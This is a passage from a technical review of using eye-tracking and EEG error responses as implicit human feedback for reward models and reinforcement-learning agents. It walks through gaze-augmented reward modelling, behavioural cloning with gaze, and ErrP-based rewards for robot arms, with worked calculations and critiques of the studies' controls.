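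For training data, the larger obstacle is that the person usually sees each item once. Showing a reader the "bleach" in answer A another 63 times would not reproduce their first reaction, because the advice would no longer surprise them, and in that time they could have clicked on B many times. Averaging their responses to 64 different bad answers would show what this person's error response generally looks like. That average helps calibrate a decoder, but it can't be used to tell whether answer A in particular contained an error.

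A developer could also show the same answer once to each of 64 people and pool their responses. Leiva and colleagues describe pooling brain responses this way to estimate how pleasant images are. The result describes the group, which might suit a developer who wants one reward model for everybody, but it removes the differences between people that a personal system would need to learn.

A decoder can still combine information from many electrodes and moments within one trial, which is how single-trial decoders do better than the 55 per cent in the example. The gain is smaller than the square-root rule would give, because neighbouring electrodes pick up much the same noise. Training on thousands of labels also averages out random errors, but not systematic ones. Some noise from the body is systematic, because long answers make people move their eyes more and funny ones make them move their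 faces.

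## Eye tracking: choices, demonstrations and reward models

People look longer at long answers whether or not they like them. Researchers need to know how looking relates to choosing before they can use looking time in place of clicks, and much of what they know comes from experiments in which people choose between snacks.

### Looking and choosing

Krajbich, Armel and Rangel (2010), in *Visual fixations and the computation and comparison of value in simple choice*, asked people to rate snack foods and then choose between pairs of them, while an eye tracker recorded which of the two they were looking at. They explained the choices with the attentional drift-diffusion model, which treats a decision as a running balance, V. The balance starts at 0 and moves up or down as evidence arrives. The person takes the left snack if it reaches +1 and the right snack if it reaches −1. In each millisecond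 spent looking at the left snack, the balance changes to

V(t + 1) = V(t) + d(r_L − θr_R) + ε,

and in each millisecond spent looking at the right snack it changes to

V(t + 1) = V(t) + d(θr_L − r_R) + ε.

Here r_L and r_R are the person's ratings of the two snacks, d sets how fast evidence builds up, and ε is random noise. The parameter θ, between 0 and 1, shrinks the value of whichever snack the person is not looking at. If θ were 1, gaze would have no effect. The best fit was about θ = 0.3, with d = 0.0002.

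A person is choosing between a chocolate bar on the left, which they rated 6, and a bag of crisps on the right, which they rated 5. Without noise, a 400-millisecond look at the chocolate adds 400 × 0.0002 × (6 − 0.3 × 5) = 0.36 to the balance. An equally long look at the crisps subtracts 400 × 0.0002 × (5 − 0.3 × 6) = 0.26, which leaves the balance at about +0.10, in favour of the chocolate. But if the look at the crisps lasts 600 milliseconds, it subtracts 0.38 and the balance falls to −0.02, so the person now leans slightly towards the snack they like less, only because they looked at it for longer.

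In this example, longer looking is associated with being chosen, but the same equations can produce long looking times for other reasons, such as a difficult choice. If both snacks have a rating of 5, a look at one cancels an equally long look at the other, and the person may look back and forth many times before noise produces a decision.

When people dislike an option, looking at it longer can even make them less likely to choose it. Suppose that the carpet answer with the bleach, A, is worth −4 to the reader and answer B is worth +3, and that the model also holds for things people dislike. With A on the left, the balance moves at −4 − 0.3 × 3 = −4.9 times d while the reader looks at A, and at 0.3 × (−4) − 3 = −4.2 times d while they look at B. It moves towards B in both cases, but faster while the reader looks at A. People also look longer at text with rare words or clumsy sentences, whatever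 they think of the content.

Papadopoulos and colleagues tested the link between looking and choosing on AI-generated images. Thirty people each made 60 choices between two images generated from the same prompt, and rated their confidence after every choice. They divided their gaze about evenly until roughly a second before the key press, then shifted towards the image they were about to choose. When they pressed the key, they were looking at that image about 80 per cent of the time. Over the whole trial, they looked at the chosen image only slightly longer than the other, for an average of 2.30 seconds compared with 2.13.

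A simple classifier used these recordings to predict the choices of people it had not been trained on, and was right 75 per cent of the time. The location of the last fixation alone gave 76 per cent. Without that feature, accuracy fell to 68 per cent (95 per cent confidence interval 61 to 74). In a product without a button, there would be no way to tell which fixation came last before the decision, so the lower figure is more relevant. Even that may be too high, because the viewing times still include the shift in gaze during the final second.

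Gaze also gave some indication of how confident people were. The number of switches between the two images separated high-confidence choices from the rest with 66 per cent accuracy, compared with 58 per cent for response time and 55 per cent for always guessing the more common category. People switched 0.38 times a second when they had low confidence and 0.31 times a second when they had high confidence. This fits the snack model, in which people look back and forth between closely matched options.

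For the *OASST-ETC Dataset*, 24 people read pairs of chatbot answers, one answer at a time, and then picked one from each pair. They spent longer per word on the answers they rejected, and fixated those words more often. The difference in total reading time per word was small, at 0.20 standard deviations. If such differences are normally distributed, the rejected answer took longer per word in just under six in ten pairs. Word length does not explain this, because the preferred answers had longer words, which normally take longer to read. However, the preferred answers also had more words, so the difference could arise because people read short answers more thoroughly.

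A larger problem with these results is that the labels "preferred" and "rejected" came from the volunteers who had ranked the answers for OASST1, the public collection of chatbot conversations used in the study. The 24 readers agreed with those labels in only 58 per cent of trials, and in one group of three the figure was 42 per cent. The result therefore describes how people read answers that other people had rejected. The study also recorded which answer each reader picked, so researchers could repeat the comparison with the readers' own preferences.

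### Showing an agent where to look

Gaze has a different use in behavioural cloning, where an agent learns to predict a demonstrator's action from what the demonstrator saw. A screen or camera image contains far more than the demonstrator used. If a warning light on the dashboard comes on whenever a driver brakes, the agent may learn to brake when the light is on. A record of the driver's gaze would show that the driver was looking at the car in front.

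*Atari-HEAD* (2020) is a large dataset of people playing 20 Atari video games, with 117 hours of play, 8 million actions and 328 million gaze samples. The players advanced the game almost frame by frame, so that slow reactions would not spoil their decisions. The researchers trained one network to predict from the screen where a player would look, and gave its predictions to a second network that copied the player's actions. They reported that adding the gaze predictions raised game performance by 115 per cent.

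Gaze can also enter through the loss, as in

L = −log π(a | s) + λ Σ_p g(p) log(g(p)/α(p)).

Here −log π(a | s) is the usual penalty for giving the demonstrator's action a low probability when the screen shows s. The sum compares g(p), the share of the person's gaze at location p, with α(p), the share of the agent's internal activity at that location. It is zero if the two maps match, and λ sets its weight. The agent needs gaze data only during training. *GABRIL* (2025) uses a gaze penalty to stop policies learned from demonstrations from relying on misleading cues in Atari games and simulated driving. In robotics, *Look, Focus, Act* (2025) recorded where operators looked while they controlled robot arms remotely. The robot then processed the area around its predicted gaze point in fine detail and everything else coarsely, which reduced computation and made the robot less sensitive to distracting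 backgrounds.

An agent given gaze data can outperform one without it for reasons other than the gaze itself. *Learning Grounded Reasoning from Human Gaze* (Sarch, Campbell and colleagues, 2026) includes controls for this. The researchers recorded 7,109 trials in which people read charts, counted objects or searched crowded pictures. A large model received each picture, the question and the list of fixations, and wrote reasoning in which every step pointed to a place in the picture. After removing wrong or inconsistent examples, the researchers trained a smaller model to imitate this reasoning from the picture and question alone. They then trained it further with reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers and did not use gaze.

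The table gives their results for different ways of using the fixations. The match to human gaze is in bits per fixation. A score of 1 means the points in the model's reasoning made a typical human fixation twice as likely as a uniform guess would. Half of the human data predicted the other half with a score of 1.97.

| Use of gaze in the training examples | Accuracy after imitation | Match to human gaze after imitation | Accuracy after reinforcement learning | Match to human gaze after reinforcement learning |
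|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.2% | 0.71 | 68.8% | 0.99 |
| A reasoning step for every fixation | 55.9% | 1.04 | 65.3% | 1.03 |
| The same, with fixations from other trials | 55.8% | 0.01 | Not tested | Not tested |
| Steps for selected fixations only | 62.8% | 0.82 | 67.3% | 0.99 |
| Fixations as a loose guide | 65.3% | 0.84 | 68.8% | 1.15 |

Forcing the model to follow every fixation lowered its accuracy by about eight points. Whether the fixations belonged to the right picture made almost no difference. People look back at things because they forget them, and check some objects only to rule them out. A model that can process the whole picture at once gains little from repeating these steps.

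When gaze served only as a loose guide, it added about one point of accuracy after imitation, but this gain disappeared after reinforcement learning. The model still matched human gaze more closely, and its statements also corresponded more reliably to the places it pointed to. Sarch and colleagues ran the mismatched-fixation control only for the strict version, so it is unclear whether the one-point gain required correctly matched gaze data.

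### From reading times to a reward model

In *The Pupil Becomes the Master* (2024), Kiegeland, Reich and colleagues made an early attempt to use gaze in preference training for language models. They built preference pairs from eye-tracking signals and used them with DPO to train a model that generates text with a given sentiment. *Seeing Eye to AI* criticises the method as specific to one task and dataset. *AlEYEgnment* (2025) used both recorded and synthetic gaze to help models judge whether sentences are grammatical, and reported better results on CoLA, a standard test of this. Fluent readers mostly agree about grammar, so replacing a particular reader's gaze with a predicted average probably loses less information than it would for preferences.

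GazeReward, the method in *Seeing Eye to AI*, is designed to work with any text and uses only synthetic gaze. It starts with up to five measures for each word: the length of the first fixation, the total reading time, the number of fixations, the share of readers who fixate the word, and the go-past time. Go-past time runs from when the eye first reaches a word until it moves past the word to the right, including any rereading of earlier words.

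Two existing models predict these measures from text. The smaller one, with 17.5 million parameters, predicts only total reading time. It was trained on the Dundee and GECO collections of reading data and on ZuCo, which also contains EEG. The larger one has 125 million parameters and predicts all five measures, but its training set contained only 800 sentences, averaging about 16 words each. Each of the underlying reading studies had between 12 and 84 participants, and they were not comparing chatbot answers.

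GazeReward then matches the predictions to the reward model's tokens, the words and parts of words it processes. For example, the smaller predictor splits "astrophotography" into three tokens and gives them reading times of 11.23, 11.49 and 10.16 in its own units. The reward model in this example splits it into five, so GazeReward divides the sum of the three times equally among them, giving each token 6.58.

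GazeReward's projector, a small network, converts the one, two or five gaze numbers for each token into a list as long as the one the reward model uses to represent a token. For Llama-3-8B, Meta's eight-billion-parameter language model, that list has 4,096 numbers.

These lists can enter the reward model in two ways. GazeAdd adds each gaze list to the list for the corresponding text token, number by number. GazeConcat puts all the gaze lists in front of the text, with a marker at each end, which roughly doubles the length of the input. The gaze predictor stays fixed during training.

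With GazeConcat and all five measures, GazeReward raised the share of OASST1 pairs that a Llama-3-8B reward model ranked correctly from 65.5 to 71.5 per cent. On HelpSteer2, a set of answers that people rated for helpfulness, GazeAdd with total reading time alone raised the share from 53.3 to 62.4 per cent. Each result is the best of six configurations, and the test sets are small, so the six-point gain on OASST1 amounts to about 25 of 416 pairs. However, every configuration beat the text-only model on average over three training runs, on both datasets and with all three language models that *Seeing Eye to AI* tested, so choosing the best configuration can't explain the whole gain.

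The largest gains came on another test, RewardBench, where the score with the Mistral-7B language model rose from 41.2 per cent with text alone to 60.5 per cent. Random guessing would score 50 per cent on such pairs, so nearly half of the improvement only brought the model up to chance. The text-only model was so weak that any addition had a lot of room to help.

A better ranking of answers matters only if it helps to train the language model that writes them. Galliamov, Titov and Pershin (2025), in *Enhancing RLHF with Human Gaze Modeling*, tested this with PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm. In one version, a GazeReward model scored the answers. In another, which they call GazeDistrib, an ordinary reward model gave an answer a single score R, and predicted reading times divided this score among its tokens:

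r_i = R · exp(t_i) / Σ_j exp(t_j),

where t_i is the predicted total reading time for token i.

Suppose that an answer consists of the four tokens "Use bleach on it", scores −2, and has predicted reading times of 1, 2, 0 and 0. The formula assigns −0.45 to "Use", −1.22 to "bleach" and −0.17 to each of the other two. Most of the penalty falls on the right word, but the predicted reading times don't reflect the fact that bleach ruins wool, and the formula would also give "bleach" most of the credit if the answer had a positive score. Because the formula uses exponentials, the division also depends on the units of reading time. Doubling all the reading times would increase the share assigned to "bleach" from 61 to 85 per cent.

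Training a model from the LLaMA family took about 41 steps to level off without gaze data, 28 with the GazeReward model and 22 with GazeDistrib. For Mistral, the figures were 53, 29 and 31. A separate reward model scored the final quality about the same in all cases, allowing for the variation between the three runs.

Any sensible way of dividing the score among the tokens might produce part of this speed-up. Galliamov and colleagues mention earlier work that divided the score according to the reward model's internal attention, without using gaze, and also found faster training. They did not include that method in their comparison.

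### Spreading reading time over nearby words

GazeReward attaches each reading time to a single word, but readers take in more than the word they are looking at. In English, useful information comes from about three or four letters to the left of the fixation and 14 or 15 to the right. *Leveraging Psychophysical Attentional Distribution for Gaze-Augmented Reward Modeling* (2026), from the Korean university KAIST, adds this to GazeReward by spreading each token's predicted reading time over its neighbours. The share that passes from token j to token i depends on an asymmetric Gaussian, a bell curve with a different width on each side:

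k(j→i) = exp(−(i − j)² / 2σ²),

where σ is σ_left for tokens before j and σ_right for j itself and the tokens after it. The new value for token i is

g_i = Σ_j T_j · k(j→i) / Σ_m k(j→m),

in which T_j is the original reading time of token j. The division by the sum ensures that spreading changes only where the reading time goes, and not the total. Training adjusts both widths along with the rest of the reward model.

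With Llama-3-8B and GazeConcat on OASST1, the widths after training averaged 0.80 to the left and 3.47 to the right. At those values, about 19 per cent of the reading time for a token in the middle of a long text stays on that token, 72 per cent moves to later tokens and 9 per cent moves to earlier ones.

Averaged over six training runs, this version ranked 74.81 per cent of the pairs correctly, compared with 69.23 per cent without spreading. On UltraFeedback, another collection of rated answers, accuracy rose from 65.65 to 74.20 per cent, and on HelpSteer2 from 59.48 to 62.64 per cent. With GazeAdd, the gains on OASST1 were only about two points.

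The KAIST researchers then varied the shape of the curve to find out which part of it mattered. Spreading the reading time evenly over one token to the left and four to the right gave 70.18 per cent accuracy, and a Gaussian with fixed widths in the same one-to-four ratio gave 71.46 per cent. Accuracy reached 74.19 per cent when training could adjust the width but had to keep it equal on both sides. The asymmetric version was only 0.62 points better, less than the standard deviation across runs of 1.3 to 1.9 points. Learning the width seems to matter much more than the asymmetry taken from human reading.

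The learned widths are also weak evidence that the model has learned how people read. On HelpSteer2, the curve extended further to the left than to the right, with average widths of 3.18 and 1.85. For OASST1, the researchers compared the curves with OB1-reader, a simulation of human reading. The rank correlation with the simulation's attention was 0.46 without spreading, 0.90 with a symmetric curve of similar overall width, and 0.91 with the asymmetric curve. Most of the resemblance comes from spreading the reading time, rather than from the asymmetry.

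All the baselines in this work already include synthetic gaze, and neither the main results nor the appendices report a text-only reward model. The 5.6-point gain on OASST1 therefore measures the benefit of spreading gaze, not of using gaze at all. The most comparable text-only results come from *Seeing Eye to AI*. The table shows both sets of results for Llama-3-8B and GazeConcat, with total reading time as the only gaze measure.

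| Dataset | Text only, *Seeing Eye to AI* | Reading time on single tokens, *Seeing Eye to AI* | Reading time on single tokens, KAIST | Reading time spread asymmetrically, KAIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OASST1 | 65.5 ± 2.1% | 69.3 ± 0.6% | 69.23 ± 4.92% | 74.81 ± 1.32% |
| HelpSteer2 | 53.3 ± 0.8% | 59.1 ± 0.2% | 59.48 ± 3.66% | 62.64 ± 1.68% |
| UltraFeedback | Not tested | Not tested | 65.65 ± 2.12% | 74.20 ± 0.46% |

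The two teams' averages for the unspread method are close, so the full method plausibly beats text alone by about nine points on both OASST1 and HelpSteer2. But the teams trained their models separately, and the KAIST team left out the longest examples. Its unspread models also varied far more from run to run, with a standard deviation of 4.92 points over six runs. At least one of those runs probably went badly, and part of the gain from spreading may come from avoiding such runs. Neither team gives a text-only figure for UltraFeedback.

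### Why gaze predicted from text might help

Synthetic gaze is a function of the text and the same for every reader. If z is the annotator's choice and g is the predicted gaze, then

P(z | text, g) = P(z | text),

because anyone who has the text and the predictor can calculate g. A perfect reward model would gain nothing from it.

The KAIST method achieved its largest gain, 8.55 points, on UltraFeedback, where the ratings came from GPT-4 rather than from people. The predicted reading times therefore can't have added information about the annotator's eye movements.

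The *OASST-ETC Dataset* also shows that predicted gaze separates preferred from rejected answers less well than recorded gaze does. It applied the larger of GazeReward's two gaze predictors to the answers its participants had read. The difference in total reading time between preferred and rejected answers was 0.20 standard deviations in the recorded data but 0.12 in the predictions. For the answers that all three readers in a group had evaluated, the recorded measures showed significant differences and the predicted ones did not.

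However, the equation describes a perfect reward model, and real ones learn from limited data. GazeReward's OASST1 training set has only 6,567 pairs, so giving the model a feature may help even if it could in principle learn that feature itself. Atari-HEAD's predicted gaze is also a function of the model's input, in this case the screen, and it still helped the copying agent by pointing it to the relevant part of the image.

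The gaze predictor is trained on human reading data to estimate which words take time to process, and these estimates may help to rank answers. Galliamov and colleagues found that their predictor gave verbs an average score of 0.27 and nouns 0.23, but words such as "the" only 0.04, so software that labels parts of speech, or a list of word frequencies, could supply much of the same information without any eye-tracking data.

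The gain could also be unrelated to reading. GazeConcat doubles the number of positions available to the reward model, and the projector adds about half a million parameters. Extra inputs that vary during training can also reduce overfitting, the tendency to memorise training examples. The gaze lists may also make the length of an answer easier to detect. Length would be a useful cue in the OASST-ETC material, which comes from OASST1, because the preferred answers there were considerably longer.

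The projector's design is another reason to check whether the reading times matter. When total reading time is the only measure, the projector multiplies it by 128 weights, adds 128 constants and rescales the results to a standard average and spread. This rescaling removes most of the difference between long and very long times, so with typical starting weights, reading times of 5 and 10 give almost the same 128 numbers, while a time of zero gives very different ones. GazeReward assigns zero to the tokens that mark the chat format, so before training the projector mostly separates these markers from words. Training could make it more sensitive to the actual times.

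A noise control would help separate these explanations by replacing the gaze numbers with random ones and keeping everything else the same, including the projector and the longer input. If accuracy rises by the same amount, the gain did not depend on the gaze data. A second control, replacing the gaze numbers with word length and frequency, would show whether eye-tracking data add anything beyond these simple facts about words. Neither the preprint of *Seeing Eye to AI* nor the KAIST paper reports either control.

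### What recorded gaze would add

Two people who read the same text can produce different recordings, so a recording can contain information that the text does not. If an annotator's recorded gaze showed that they never reached the word "bleach", a developer might give their click less weight. Papadopoulos and colleagues found that frequent switching between two images is a modest sign of low confidence.

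Recorded gaze could also replace the predicted reading times in GazeDistrib, so that the words this annotator looked at longest would receive the largest share of the score. But an annotator may look at a sentence for a long time because it is interesting or because it is wrong, among other reasons. If the annotator preferred an answer overall but looked longest at a sentence that was wrong, the formula would give that sentence the most credit. The developer would first need to find out why the annotator had stopped there.

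Recorded gaze also has a practical drawback. A reward model has to score millions of new answers that nobody has read, so it can't require a recording as input the way GazeReward requires predicted gaze features. Recordings can only be used during training, to supply or weight labels or as an additional target. For example, a model trained to predict both the annotator's choice and their reading times could learn from the gaze and later score answers from the text alone. *Seeing Eye to AI* describes earlier language-processing systems that used gaze in this way.

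The existing eye-tracking datasets are small for such training. The image study has 1,800 choices. OASST-ETC has 652 annotated answers, which form 326 pairs, about a twentieth of the number of pairs in GazeReward's OASST1 training set. Sarch and colleagues have more data, with 7,109 trials, but these trials use questions with correct answers and contain no preferences.

In OASST-ETC, several people read many of the same answers, which makes it possible to compare their gaze on identical text. Researchers could train a model to predict each reader's choice from the text and that reader's gaze, then replace the gaze with that of another person who read the same pair. If accuracy fell, the recorded gaze must have contained something about the individual reader's preference, because the text would not have changed.

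## EEG error responses as a reward for agents

The error-related potential (ErrP) in a person's EEG is a fairly direct sign that they have noticed an error, which a long look at a sentence is not. Researchers have tried to use it as automatic negative feedback for training robots and game-playing agents while a person only watches.

### What the error response looks like

When someone presses the wrong key in a fast reaction task, the voltage over the front and middle of the scalp dips within about a tenth of a second. A positive wave follows a little further back on the head, and its size varies with how aware the person is of the mistake. In *Errare machinale est*, Chavarriaga, Sobolewski and Millán (2014) trace the dip to the anterior cingulate cortex, a region deep in the middle of the frontal lobes.

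A machine's error produces a similar sequence, but it starts later because the person first has to see what the machine did. The table gives typical peaks from experiments reviewed in *Error-Related Potentials in Reinforcement Learning-Based Brain-Machine Interfaces* (Xavier Fidêncio, Klaes and Iossifidis, 2022).

| Error | Time zero | Main peaks |
|---|---|---|
| The person presses the wrong key | Key press | Negative at 80 ms, positive at 200–500 ms |
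| A cursor disobeys the person's command | Cursor movement | Positive at 200 ms, negative at 250 ms, positive at 320 ms |
| The person watches a cursor move the wrong way | Cursor movement | Positive at 200 ms, negative at 260 ms, positive at 330 ms |
| The person watches a robot make an error | Robot movement | Positive at 300 ms, negative at 400 ms |

The peaks vary even between similar tasks, and Xavier Fidêncio and colleagues could not identify a single waveform for each type of error. Developers therefore need labelled recordings from a task similar to their own and can't rely on a template from the literature.

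People also respond less strongly when they only monitor a machine than when they control it, according to Chavarriaga and colleagues. *Beyond passive observation* describes the same weaker response to other people's errors, with the positive wave arriving as late as 600 milliseconds. This is inconvenient for training agents, because the person usually just watches.

The brain's response to rare events can also look like an error response, as can eye movements. Rare events produce similar waves whether or not they are errors, and errors are usually rare. Chavarriaga and colleagues describe experiments in which 40 or 50 per cent of the actions were wrong. The response kept its shape but became smaller, so rarity explains only part of it. If a cursor's errors always go to the left, a decoder can score well by detecting leftward eye movements, so careful experiments balance the directions.

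### From an action to a reward

In *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning using EEG-based Implicit Human Feedback*, Xu, Agarwal and colleagues (2020) had a person watch an agent learn to find its way through a maze on a screen. The agent moved every 1.5 seconds, and the game sent each move to the recording software, which marked its time in the EEG. For each move, the researchers cut out an 800-millisecond window and corrected it against the voltage in the 200 milliseconds before the move. They then combined the signals from the electrodes in the way that best separated errors from correct moves, and a classifier turned the result into a score.

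The simplest reward uses a yes-or-no label. The formula r′ = r + βh, which adds a weighted human signal to the task reward, then becomes

r′ = r − βe,

where e is 1 if the decoder reports an error and 0 otherwise. A sparse task reward might be 1 when the agent reaches the exit and 0 for every other move, so without the EEG the agent learns nothing until it first stumbles on the exit. The decoded penalty gives it some information after every move.

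*Accelerating Reinforcement Learning via Error-Related Human Brain Signals* keeps the decoder's probability of an error, p, and uses

r′ = r + β(0.5 − p).

With β = 0.3, a move with p = 0.9 loses 0.12, and a doubtful one with p = 0.55 loses only 0.015. A yes-or-no label with a cut-off of 0.5 would subtract the full 0.3 in both cases. Using the probability limits the damage from uncertain decisions, provided the decoder's confidence is justified. The probability doesn't measure how bad the error was, since a decoder can assign a high probability that a person noticed a trivial mistake.

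The same research group's other robot study, *Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, uses 1 − p instead of 0.5 − p, which adds a constant bonus to every step. The bonus makes no difference if all episodes have the same length, as they did in that study. But if episodes ended when the agent succeeded, the agent could collect more reward by delaying success.

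### False alarms

Suppose that an agent takes 1,000 actions, of which 100 are wrong, and that the decoder has a sensitivity of 80 per cent and a specificity of 80 per cent. It detects 80 of the 100 errors. It also reports an error for 20 per cent of the 900 correct actions, which makes 180 false alarms. Only 80 of its 260 alarms are real, so its precision is 31 per cent. In general,

precision = sensitivity × q / [sensitivity × q + (1 − specificity) × (1 − q)],

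where q is the share of actions that are wrong. The same decoder has a precision of 80 per cent when half the actions are wrong, and 4 per cent when one in a hundred is. To reach 80 per cent precision with 10 per cent errors, it would need a specificity of almost 98 per cent. Accuracy hides the problem. This decoder is right 80 per cent of the time, but a decoder that never reported an error would be right 90 per cent of the time.

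If a robot stopped whenever the decoder reported an error, about seven in ten stops would be unnecessary, which would be hard to tolerate. False alarms are less of a problem for a learning agent. If each alarm subtracts one point, a wrong action loses 0.8 points on average and a correct one loses 0.2. If the decoder's mistakes are random, the agent needs to try each action only about four times before this gap of 0.6 is twice the standard deviation of the estimated difference. With a sensitivity and specificity of 60 per cent, the gap shrinks to 0.2 and the agent needs 48 tries of each action.

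This calculation does not cover systematic mistakes. If the watcher flinches whenever a robot arm moves fast, and the decoder classifies the flinch as an error response, the agent will learn to move slowly. A robot arm is also rarely in exactly the same situation twice, so it must pool feedback from similar situations, and the pooling may be wrong.

### Early experiments

Engineers first used ErrPs to undo mistakes. Chavarriaga and colleagues describe an experiment in which two people steered a cursor by imagining movements, and the system moved the cursor back whenever it detected an error response. The decoder was about 80 per cent accurate, and the error rate fell from about 30 per cent to under 9 per cent. The system did not learn from the mistakes it corrected.

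In 2010, Iturrate and colleagues used the EEG error response as a reward. According to Poole and Lee, a simulated robot arm had to learn to choose the middle of five objects. It received a reward of −0.5 or −1 for a detected error, depending on its severity, and +1 for any other choice. The arm learned the task. Because there were only five possible actions and the response to each was immediate, it was clear which action had caused the response.

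Kim, Kirchner and colleagues (2017) used a task in which only the person knew the right answer. The person made a hand gesture, and a robot arm had to learn which of its actions matched it. The robot received a reward of 0 when the decoder detected an error response and 1 otherwise, and it eventually learned the mapping. Like Iturrate's team, they used no task reward, so the robot learned only from the decoder's output. Poole and Lee classify both studies as proofs of concept because neither compared the method with other ways of learning.

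The error response can also indicate a pairwise preference. In an experiment by Luo and colleagues, reviewed by Poole and Lee, people watched two short clips of an agent and silently decided which they preferred. The program then picked one clip at random. If it picked the other clip, the person's brain was likely to produce an error response, which indicated their choice. The decoder was right only 67 per cent of the time, but agents trained on these preferences did just slightly worse than agents trained on explicit answers. Poole and Lee also describe a navigation experiment by Akinola and colleagues in which the feedback generally helped when decoding accuracy was above 65 per cent. Results were worst near 60 per cent, which fits the steep increase in the number of tries calculated above.

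Xu and colleagues tested larger environments with three simple grid games. They measured performance by the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that the decoder scores a random error higher than a random correct move. Averaged over five people, the AUC was 0.89 for the maze and 0.83 and 0.77 for the other two games. A decoder trained on Catch, a game in which a cart catches falling eggs, still reached about 0.81 on the maze. Such transfer is useful because researchers could train a decoder on a game with a known solution, where labelled errors are easy to obtain, and then use it on an unsolved game, where an agent needs feedback most.

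Their first method penalized the agent for every move the decoder flagged as an error. It sped up learning but took an average of about 2,070 labels per training run, or 52 minutes of watching at 1.5 seconds a move. Each person's session on a game lasted less than 15 minutes, and the results average ten training runs, so most of these labels must have been reused or simulated rather than recorded live as the agent learned.

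Their second method collected all the feedback before training. People watched 20 complete attempts at the maze, and the researchers used the decoded labels to estimate how the person would have played. They assumed that the person would choose action a in situation s with probability

π(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a)/τ) / Σ_b exp(Q(s, b)/τ),

where Q is a learned score for each action and τ sets how random the choices are. Training raised the probability of moves without an error response and lowered that of moves with one. The researchers then worked backwards from Q to a reward for each step,

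r_h(s, a) = Q(s, a) − γ max_b Q(s′, b),

in which s′ is the next situation and γ is the discount factor. A further term, which depends only on the situation, smooths this reward where there are few labels. Its weight starts at 3 and falls by a factor of about 2.7 every 80 episodes, so decoding errors matter less as the agent gains experience with the real task reward.

This method used an average of 506 labels, about a quarter as many as before. Xu and colleagues report that it made training 2.25 times as fast as without EEG, and it also beat the method that applied a penalty after every move. All the agents eventually solved the maze, so the method improved training speed but not final performance.

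They also asked online workers to judge the maze agent's moves, pressing one key for "correct" and another for "wrong". At 1.5 seconds a move, and after excluding people who had answered less than half the time, the workers correctly labelled 74 per cent of the correct moves but only 53 per cent of the wrong ones. EEG decoding in a group of 12 people averaged 70 and 73 per cent respectively. This suggests an advantage for EEG under time pressure, but it compares paid online workers with participants in a laboratory. The workers also had to press a key after every move, which was harder than pressing one only for errors, and most of them wanted at least 1.5 seconds between moves.

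### Robot arms trained on recorded EEG

Researchers at Korea University applied the method to a simulated robot arm in *Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (2025). The arm had to pick up a can, carry it past four obstacles and put it down at a goal. One group of agents received a sparse reward for success, with a penalty for collisions. A second group also received a hand-written reward for staying close to an ideal path, and a third received the sparse reward plus 1 − p from an EEG decoder. The EEG came from 12 people, and the researchers trained five agents for each person.

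Most of the decoders were 70 to 90 per cent accurate, though a few were barely better than chance. In the last third of training, agents with EEG feedback succeeded in 39 per cent of test episodes, compared with none for agents with the sparse reward and 54 per cent for those with the hand-written reward. The study calls the EEG and hand-written rewards comparable, which overstates their similarity given the 15-point gap. The standard deviations were 39 and 45 points, so individual agents were typically far above or below the average. *Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Neural Feedback for Human-Aligned Robot Control* (Kim, 2025) reports the same experiment and results, so the thesis is not a replication.

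The arms with EEG feedback took less direct paths than the arms with the hand-written reward. The study attributes this to people's preference for keeping well clear of obstacles. However, nobody watched or rated these paths, so the experiment can't show that people preferred them.

*Accelerating Reinforcement Learning via Error-Related Human Brain Signals* used the 0.5 − p formula and trained for 250,000 steps instead of 150,000. The feedback came from decoders for the same number of people, and the researchers varied its weight.

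| Weight of the EEG signal | Success rate | Mean collisions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (sparse reward only) | 22% | 2.54 |
| 0.1 | 33% | 2.98 |
| 0.2 | 30% | 3.74 |
| 0.3 | 37% | 2.41 |
| 0.4 | 26% | 3.40 |
| 0.5 | 14% | 1.86 |

At a weight of 0.3, agents learned faster than with the sparse reward for nearly all 12 people. The study also reports fewer collisions, but three of the five weights produced more than the sparse reward did. At 0.5, the arm became too cautious, with few collisions and even fewer successes. The earlier study tried 0.1, 0.4 and 0.7, and found that 0.7 worked best. A developer therefore could not simply copy a weight from one task to the next, and would need more training runs to find the right one.

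Both studies replayed EEG from a public dataset during training rather than recording it live. Ehrlich and Cheng had collected the data while people interacted with a real robot, and none of those people had seen the simulated arm. Xavier Fidêncio and colleagues describe what appears to be the same dataset, in which the person pressed a key to indicate a direction and the robot turned its head in that direction or another.

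The studies describe feeding the recordings to the decoder in sequence, but they don't explain how the recordings were paired with the arm's actions. If the pairing ignored the actions, the reward was noise, and the arm couldn't have learned from it which actions were wrong. If the program chose an error recording whenever the arm made an error, it needed another way to recognise errors, and the EEG only added noise to that. Neither study reports a control with random rewards drawn from the same distribution, which would help show whether the rewards depended on the arm's actions.

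The replay also obscures how long the labels would take to collect. Recording 150,000 two-second windows would take 83 hours, so the researchers must have reused the same windows many times. Their results suggest roughly how much decoding noise an agent can tolerate, but they don't show that a person could train a robot arm by watching it.

### When the error has no clear beginning

When a cursor jumps one square at a time, each jump gives an exact starting point for the EEG window. A robot arm drifting towards a bottle gives no such point, because one person may notice the problem early and another just before the collision. In the cursor experiments, the negative and positive peaks were only about 70 milliseconds apart, so a timing error of that size puts one peak where the other should be in the decoder's input.

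*Error-related potentials during continuous feedback* explains that most earlier systems avoided the problem by using separate steps. The decoder can instead run all the time, as in *Online asynchronous detection of error-related potentials* (2020), but this gives it many more chances to be wrong. If it checks ten windows a second and wrongly reports an error in 1 per cent of them, it produces six false alarms a minute. *Decoding Error-Related Potentials under Multisensory Feedback with Varying Congruency* (2026) tests ways of training decoders to cope with variable timing, which is still a research problem.

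Because human responses are delayed, it is also hard to match a response to one of several quick actions. Poole and Lee add that people sometimes react before the error, when they see a collision coming. An agent that attributes the response only to earlier actions would then miss the collision.

### Responses that fade, and errors that become rare

An untrained agent makes errors constantly, so people come to expect them. This should weaken the ErrP if, as one common explanation holds, the brain is responding to the difference between the expected and the actual outcome. Someone who has watched a robot drop a cup 50 times may dislike the 51st drop just as much but respond to it less. The response also weakens when people lose interest, which is likely after an hour of watching a robot fail. It doesn't disappear permanently, however. Chavarriaga and colleagues cite decoders that worked as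 well several months after calibration as they had at first.

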